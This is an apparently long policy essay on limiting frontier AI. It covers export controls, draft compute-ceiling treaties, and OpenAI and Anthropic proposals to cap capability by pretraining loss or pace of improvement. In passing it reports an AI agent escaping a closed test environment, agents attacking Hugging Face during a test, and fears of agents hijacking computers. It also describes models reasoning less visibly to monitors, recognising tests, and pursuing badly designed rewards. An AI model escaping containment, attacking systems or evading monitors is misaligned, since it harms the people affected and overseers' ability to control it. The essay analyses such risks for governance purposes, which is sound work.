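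AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreigners use the model through a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out.

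The prohibited AI categories depend on the data a model was trained on and whom it serves, and they set no threshold for compute or benchmark scores. A model for managing a military network would stay on the list even if it were small and years behind the frontier. Rising efficiency therefore cannot make these categories obsolete the way it does a compute threshold. However, foreign officials would struggle to check what data a Chinese company had used. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

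### Behind the leader, or ahead of the public

The Diffusion Framework's threshold for models and China's exemption both depend on what is already available to everyone, whereas a sliding scale depends on what the leader has. To compare the two approaches, suppose that one control covers models trained with at least a tenth of the leader's compute, that another uses the Framework's test, and that training methods don't change.

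| Event | Threshold tied to the leader | Threshold tied to the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| The leader has a closed model trained with 10^27 FLOP; the best open model took 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| The leader trains a closed model with 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| A follower publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| The leader publishes its 5 × 10^27 model | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 |

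When the leader trains its stronger model, the first control stops covering models between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26, so a rival could buy a model that it had no other way to get, since nothing as capable can be downloaded yet. When the follower publishes its model, the only models the second control stops covering are those no better than a free one. The first control still restricts closed models between 5 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26, which is pointless if the aim is to deny a rival that level of capability.

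The second approach resembles the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues proposed for supercomputers, which was the level that governments can no longer keep from spreading, but it updates automatically. It is also easier to measure, because anyone can download the best open model and test it. However, the exemption applies because controlling the technology has become futile, and the technology may still be dangerous.

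The two approaches also differ in who can raise the threshold. A threshold tied to the leader rises only when the leader builds something better, and the leader can delay the increase by keeping the new model secret. Anyone with a strong enough model can raise a threshold tied to open models by publishing that model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the strongest open models, so under the Framework one of their releases could have loosened an American export control without any American official's consent.

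A company would have had little commercial reason to publish a model for that purpose, because the release would exempt only closed models no better than the one it had given away. A government might have a stronger reason if an agreement lifted restrictions on its own developers once a capability became public. It could pay a company to release a model just above the limit, and nobody could reverse the release. Treaty drafters could reduce this risk by excluding releases that a party had arranged or that broke the agreement, but enforcing the exclusion would require a way to prove where a model came from.

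China's draft would put open-source exports through simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne, so a Chinese developer would apparently still need approval to publish restricted technology for the first time. Officials could then decide when a Chinese technology becomes public and drops out of the controls. The American Framework would give the US government less control, because developers could publish the weights of a model of any size without a licence. Neither government could stop a foreign developer from publishing something equivalent.

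Fixed chip limits are the hardest for outsiders to change. Nvidia could design chips to fit under them and lobby for exceptions, but only the US government could change the limits or grant the licences.

### How China has responded

Beijing restricted imports of chips that Washington had approved for sale. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the Chinese government had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on superior Nvidia hardware.

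Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200 and which American companies may not export to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, a lawyer who specialises in export controls, said the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, Chinese developers could rent the chips abroad, and the limits on shipments were a misleading guide to how far behind they were.

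The November rule is meant to close that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports.

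These changes also help explain why Beijing has been reluctant to depend on chips that require American permission, however good they are. A Chinese company that planned its data centres around the chips it could legally buy from Nvidia would have had to revise its plans in October 2022, October 2023, April 2025, July 2025, January 2026 and November 2026.

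## Draft treaties with a compute ceiling: a line that must come down

Export controls restrict what a rival can build but not what the country imposing them can build. Several groups of researchers have instead proposed treaties that would forbid everyone, including the United States and China, from training models above a fixed amount of compute. No government has adopted one. The definition in such a treaty would have to keep working for years or decades as training methods changed.

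### Four ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, four of which specify a compute ceiling. The most detailed of the four is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for training runs above an agreed threshold. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

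| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Monitored, reported or licensed above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 Nvidia H100s must be monitored |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP a second, ban above 10^19 |
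| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting above 10^18 FLOP a second, ban above 10^20 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. When Scher and colleagues chose 10^24, between 50 and 100 existing models were above it, so their treaty would keep new training runs below the existing frontier. A ceiling of 10^27 was higher than any training run Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025. It would eventually stop growth in training compute, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26, so the company could still train one with ten times as much compute.

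Aguirre would also count the compute used to run a model. That matters because a developer can get better answers from a small model by letting it reason for longer, and a limit on training compute alone does not restrict this.

Earlier proposals varied even more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds of 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, 10^23 from Tolga Bilge, 10^24 from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. Miotti therefore helped write both the lowest proposal and one of the two highest, which is a million times higher. The two documents may not use their numbers for quite the same purpose, but the increase is awkward for a group of authors who generally hold that the threshold has to fall.

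### Who has to stop

Aguirre's website, Keep the Future Human, gives the usual reason for making a ban international: a developer can get around a local one by moving. Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues therefore binds every party and everyone within its jurisdiction, with no exemption for the United States or China. In this respect the draft is stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their weapons.

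The United States and China get more power than any other country. Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can start anywhere in the world, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing at the data centre. A Brazilian company, for example, would need both inspectors' approval to train a medium-sized model.

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, even above the ceiling, for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Existing models could stay in use. Countries that did not join could not buy AI chips from members, and they would face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if they tried to build superintelligence.

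Some of the older proposals exempt a jointly run laboratory. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's plan would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for an international institution and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. National developers would stop at the lower limit, and the frontier would keep rising under shared ownership until it reached the upper one.

### Why the ceiling does not follow the leader

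None of the four ceilings depends on how much compute the leading model used, because the drafters want to prevent artificial superintelligence altogether. Scher and colleagues define this as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Such a system would be no safer if a rival had a better one, and a limit that rose with the leading model's compute would eventually permit it.

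A relative line would also have odd effects in a treaty that binds the leader, and makes more sense where someone is still allowed to train larger models. Suppose the rule forbade any new model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. The line would stay where it was at signing unless someone broke the rule and set a new record. If a state secretly trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the legal limit for everyone would rise to 10^27 FLOP once the model was discovered.

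The drafters chose compute because a developer can calculate it before training and inspectors can check it against the number of chips, not because they think it measures danger well. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training it. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is legally presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. The EU's AI Act also relies on a presumption, but it lets a developer argue that its model is harmless, whereas the MIRI draft allows exceptions only by prior permission.

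The authors set the ceiling a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They expected models trained with that much compute to be safe with the methods of 2025, and wanted some margin for better methods. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. That limit meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974, because kilotons measure the force of the explosion. A compute ceiling lacks this stability because it limits an input to training, and the capability that a given amount of compute produces changes as methods improve.

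### How long a fixed ceiling lasts

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes C₀ operations to reach today, and that better methods divide the requirement by r each year. After t years it takes C₀ / r^t. It falls to a ceiling T, and becomes legal to build, when

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln(r).

If the capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the ceiling is 10^24, the time for the requirement to fall to the ceiling is ln(100) / ln(r). The table shows this time for three limits, using the low, middle and high estimates of how fast requirements fall.

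| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The table has no column for a ceiling of 10^27 because that ceiling would permit the capability from the start. At 10^22, the developer would no longer even have to report the training run under the MIRI draft.

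Each tenfold cut in the ceiling gains only as much time as the one before, however low the ceiling already is. To keep the same danger out of reach, the parties would have to divide the ceiling by r every year. At the sixfold rate, a ceiling of 10^24 would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^21 within three years, little more than twice the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP may already be out of date. When Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, they described two models as only slightly above it: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. If methods have since become six times more efficient, a developer could now match either model without exceeding the ceiling. Scher and colleagues warned that models at the ceiling would be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any treaty took effect.

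Developers can also get around a training limit without better methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a developer who trains a large model, never releases it, and distils it into one below the threshold. A treaty could forbid new large models, but developers could still distil those that already exist when it is signed.

These calculations use rates from a period of open competition, when thousands of researchers were trying to make training more efficient and could test their ideas on enormous clusters. A treaty that closed those clusters would presumably slow them down. If r fell to 1.5, the compute needed for the capability would take more than eleven years to fall to 10^24. The time it takes therefore depends heavily on whether the treaty restricts research as well as training.

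### How the MIRI draft would lower the line

Under Article III, the technical body can propose new thresholds. Its director-general can also change them at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it makes tightening them equally hard. If China thought a lower ceiling would hurt its companies more than American ones, it could refuse, and the old ceiling would stay in force while methods improved. At the sixfold annual rate, two years of deadlock would make the ceiling 36 times too high. American supercomputer controls instead became too strict whenever officials did nothing, and manufacturers lobbied to have them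 updated. No industry would gain from lobbying for a lower AI ceiling. A rule that lowered the ceiling every year unless both powers agreed to stop would suit the drafters' aim better.

Other authors want regular reviews. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil's proposal has members meet in Geneva at least once a year to revisit the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought compute thresholds might need revision every couple of months.

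Deciding how far to lower the ceiling requires measuring how much training methods have improved. Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained within the treaty's limits. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP performs as well as one that took 10^24 two years earlier, methods have improved tenfold and the ceiling should fall by the same factor. But training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The tests would therefore mostly measure the approved techniques, and a secret project using newer ones could be well ahead.

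Article VIII tries to slow the rate of improvement by restricting research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that otherwise inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually people's home computers. They also worry that a large advance could come with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

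### The closing window

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued in August 2026 that governments may lose the ability to enforce any such ceiling. The parties can lower the limit as training methods improve, but better methods also make dangerous training possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and a lower limit would not stop training on those clusters.

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The authors calculated that 16 of these chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The table extends their figures to larger hidden clusters, assuming that these use their chips as efficiently. It also includes Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on spotting such sites by satellite.

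| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Visible by satellite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 2,000 years | No |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 320 years | No, it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually, unless someone hides it |

Large data centres stand out in satellite images because of their cooling equipment. One classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten examined found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster just too small to be seen reliably could exceed the MIRI ceiling in a couple of days but would need years to exceed a ceiling of 10^27. The higher ceiling is therefore far easier to verify, though the lower one rules out a larger number of dangerous models.

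Besides using satellites, inspectors could trace chips through sales records, and all the leading chips come from a few factories. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million chips, enough for about a thousand clusters of a thousand chips each, might remain unaccounted for.

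Small clusters might also train a model together over the internet. Ansari cites work showing that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, though it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with the frontier. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Each would intrude further on people doing nothing dangerous.

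A limit on training also works only while existing models are safe to leave running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much. Once a model can do AI research well enough to produce a dangerous successor, inspectors must also control what people use it for.

Barnett says nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and recommends acting early for that reason. Governments could locate existing chips now, require new ones to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting. Waiting for better technology is also risky. Ansari reports an estimate that chips able to enforce such rules would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. At the sixfold rate in the example above, the dangerous capability would need only 10^22 FLOP after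 about five years, possibly before the chips were ready.

Much of this case comes from MIRI, whose staff wrote the draft treaty, the closing-window paper and the study with the highest estimate of efficiency gains. But the argument does not depend on that estimate. Even at the threefold rate, a two-year training run on 16 unmonitored chips, started a little over four years from now, could produce the capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

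### Objections and replies

Critics object that the numbers are arbitrary, and Scher and colleagues agree that theirs are guesses. They argue that the parties should start low and adjust, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and setting the ceiling too high could be an irreversible mistake. This is a good reason to prefer a low number, but it doesn't establish how low. Ansari cites a warning that lowering compute thresholds far enough to block small but dangerous models would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and commercial work. If the ceiling has to fall every year, that disruption will keep growing.

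The authors acknowledge that countries would also give up the benefits of better AI, that industry would bear costs, and that America would lose its lead. They note that people could keep using existing models, chip production could continue, and narrow systems for medicine or driving could be exempted. These concessions would preserve much of what AI could do when the treaty was signed, but little of what it might have done later. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mainly on the probability of catastrophe. The authors consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million would see little reason to sign.

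Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for clearer evidence before stopping. They say that developers cannot tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that stopping is much harder afterwards.

The research ban is the hardest part to defend on practical grounds. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and automated code reviews. But an earlier study by Barnett found that about half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

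Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test which of its ideas work at scale. If it tried to borrow a large monitored cluster, inspectors could search its code for unfamiliar methods. The people capable of advancing the frontier probably number in the tens of thousands at most, and many would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

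Scher is uncertain whether states could verify a research ban, and the answer may depend on when they try. As long as research needs human experts, a secret project has to recruit people who might talk, and Scher rates whistleblowing among the most useful verification methods. AI companies are working to automate that research. Once they succeed, a secret project will need chips and a copy of a capable model but very few people, so hardly anyone will be in a position to report it.

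## The laboratories' proposals of 2026: limits measured against people

A treaty ceiling on training compute weakens every time someone finds a better training method. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies such a treaty would bind, proposed limits that avoid this problem. OpenAI would limit how far AI exceeds human ability, and Anthropic's chief executive would limit how fast AI improves. Neither limit depends on a fixed amount of compute or on a comparison with the leading model.

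### How far above people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

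One way to write the idea is to allow a model of capability m if m ≤ H(t) + s(t), where H(t) is human ability at time t and s(t) is the margin above it that current safeguards justify. Suppose the best human experts score 100 on some scale and safeguards justify a margin of 40, so the limit is 140. If the leading model improves from 130 to 170 while safeguards stay the same, the limit remains 140. It rises to 160 only if better monitoring justifies a margin of 60.

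A company therefore cannot make its older model acceptable by building a stronger one, which the Seoul definition allowed. The limit also needs no review date, because it moves when the danger changes.

Human ability and the margin are both hard to define. Human ability could mean that of a typical adult, a leading specialist or a large organisation. If it includes people working with AI tools, H(t) rises whenever AI improves, so the limit still partly follows the frontier. The margin depends on whose safeguards count. If one company invents a good monitoring system and the limit rises for everyone, a careless rival may build a stronger model without installing the system. Making each developer prove its own safeguards would prevent this, but developers would then have different limits.

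Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They want shared rules because a cautious company can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

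### A score for predicting text

OpenAI favours measuring progress by pretraining loss or its equivalent, perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier. The argument is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, so a measure of prediction should track general ability even if AI takes over much of the development work.

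Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss and perplexity. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then averages the results over the whole text to get the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

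Suppose the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Then:

loss = (0.6931 + 0.2231 + 1.3863) / 3 = 0.7675

perplexity = e^0.7675 = 2.15

On average, the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI uses code from its own codebase that it has kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company has tracked the score since at least 2019 and has used internal code since GPT-3.5. The table combines that article's figures with those in 机器之心, which also gives the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

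| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | – |

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that as the loss fell, the models learned to converse fluently, then to hack at an expert level, and most recently to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more major capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. A limit just above 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities and could not be aimed at a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons.

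A loss of 0.76 also does not show how far a model is above or below a human expert. Researchers can learn that only by giving models with that loss work that humans do. OpenAI would still need such tests to turn "relative to people" into a number.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or another AI read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limits would be fixed numbers that stayed in force until the milestone was reached, however far the frontier could otherwise have advanced.

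### How soon such a limit would apply

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models, leaving out the unreleased model, and dated the sevenfold speed-up to February 2026. The difference in pace matters when choosing a limit. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 almost two and a half years.

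gw, who thinks OpenAI was catching up, cites Brockman's description of a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. The record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

The break could also be a flaw in the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

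Anthropic's figures make it less likely that measurement error alone explains the change, because the company used different text and its loss also fell faster in 2026. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026 and by about 0.043 a year from then until November. That rate roughly doubled, compared with a sevenfold increase at OpenAI. Pretraining probably sped up at both companies, and OpenAI's recovery probably explains much of the rest of its increase.

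### Anthropic's curve and its objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published those figures on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, which scored 179.4 on the capability index. 机器之心 reports that the curve also includes three unreleased models from 2026. The August model had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, the September model had a loss of 0.231 and scored 181.8, and the November model had a loss of 0.225 and scored 186.3.

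By August, Anthropic had an internal model that nearly matched the loss of Fable 5.2, and by November it had one that scored almost seven points higher on the index. Outsiders who judged the frontier by released models would have underestimated it. A limit that covers only released models would also miss unreleased models that a company uses in its own research.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss condenses broad ability into one number and does not saturate as easily as a benchmark. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

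Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which scores 22 points higher with almost the same loss, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The 22-point difference is more than twice the gap between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

Developers could also make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) declines near the end of training, adding other training objectives, and training models to generate text by methods other than predicting the next token. Such a model could perform just as well after reinforcement learning. Customers pay for what the finished model can do, so a developer that wanted a lower capability score would have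 to sell a worse product or lie about it.

A company under a loss limit wants its model to do badly on the test text, so inspectors would have to tell deliberate underperformance from an ordinary design choice. With a benchmark, a company that wants a high ranking may train on the test questions, and inspectors can look for copied answers. Davidmanheim, a LessWrong user who criticised OpenAI's proposal, still thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though easy enough for a developer that deliberately sabotages it.

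The last drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If a task's reward is badly designed, heavy training can teach the model to pursue a high score in ways its developers did not intend.

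In support, Kaplan cited an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. The scores for misaligned behaviour were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. This evidence is weak because it covers one generation of one company's models and because, as Kaplan acknowledged, Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

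Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models doing more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, which leaves less for monitors to read. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had also become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan replied that the models used as monitors would improve too. That is plausible, but a monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down, so the reply does not refute OpenAI's case for limiting pretraining.

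Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model, rather than relying on a single limit. These would include a general capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work still involves people. Outside evaluators with access much like an employee's would test internal models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them. A treaty that used all these measures would need a rule for cases where they give conflicting results. If exceeding the limit on any one measure stopped development, the agreement would be strict but harder to game.

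### Why the two companies' scores do not compare

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Comparing the figures directly would put Anthropic far ahead. Under a limit of 0.68, every OpenAI model would be legal, while Claude 1, with a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, would have broken the rule more than three years earlier.

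Loss per token depends partly on how a model divides text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models both give a six-letter word a probability of one eighth. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is ln 8, or 2.08 per token. The second divides the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 per token. The models predict the word equally well, but the second appears to have a third of the loss. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters gives both models the same result, 0.35 per letter.

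OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is easy, but differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on code written in OpenAI's style will predict OpenAI's code better without being more capable in general.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public datasets from different years. They compared the models on benchmark questions, because loss on one fixed text could not fairly compare models that had learned from different data. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency twelvefold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Data is therefore one of the main ways models differ, and treaty members could not treat its effect as a small error.

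A treaty would need a common test text covering several subjects and languages, and an independent body would have to keep it secret for as long as the limit lasted. The treaty would have to express loss per character or per byte, and specify when in training to measure it and how much preceding text the model may see. Inspectors would need access to the raw pretrained model, since a score that a company calculates itself gives a rival little assurance. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. The treaty would also need a separate test for models that do not work by predicting the next token.

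### A limit on speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September that developers should slow the rate at which models improve so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

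The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support because they are legally difficult, presumably under competition law.

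*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

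The 14-day wait has a modest effect. Anthropic's three unreleased models came about six and a half weeks apart on average. If each model mainly helped build the next, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle to eight and a half weeks and slow progress by about a quarter. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. One advantage of the rule is that a company can apply it to its own models without knowing anything about a rival's.

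A limit on level forbids m > T for as long as T stays in place. A limit on speed can be written as F(t) ≤ F(t₀) + v × (t − t₀), where F(t₀) is the frontier when the limit begins and v is the permitted improvement per year. Under a speed limit, every level eventually becomes legal. If the frontier is at 180 and a dangerous capability appears at 240, slowing progress from 20 points a year to 10 means the danger arrives in six years instead of three. Whether that is enough depends on what researchers learn in the extra three years. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The MIRI treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence altogether, which a speed limit would only delay.

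The effect on followers depends mainly on whether the limit applies to each developer or only to the frontier. Suppose the leader scores 180, a follower scores 160, and each would improve by 20 points a year without the limit.

| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No speed limit | 220 | 200 |
| No developer may improve its own best model by more than 10 a year | 200 | 180 |
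| Only the frontier is limited, to a rise of 10 a year | 200 | 200 |

If the limit applies to each developer, the follower stays 20 points behind, but its lag doubles from one year to two because 20 points of progress now takes twice as long. If only the frontier is limited, the follower catches up in two years and then has to slow down as well. A follower would therefore welcome a limit on the frontier alone but have good reason to reject one on each developer.

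Amodei wants pacing to preserve "the United States' lead in AI". That goal is compatible with a limit on every developer, or with a limit on the frontier if something else slows the followers. Amodei would also keep the export controls on chips, which could slow Chinese developers. A follower outside the agreement could ignore the limit, and the leader's slowdown would help it catch up.

Pretraining loss is better suited to a limit on speed than to a limit on level, because the shape of a company's own loss curve is enough to show whether it has slowed down. Mowshowitz thinks the path of loss within one company's models matters most at first. But companies would still have an incentive to game the score, and it would still not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

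### Critics of an evolving limit

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right for now, because the proposal has no initial number and no one to enforce it, so it cannot yet stop any model. But a limit that can rise may be effective if the condition for raising it is demanding and someone other than the developer judges whether it has been met. Pachocki's monitoring milestone could work this way if developers agreed beforehand on the test a new monitor had to pass.

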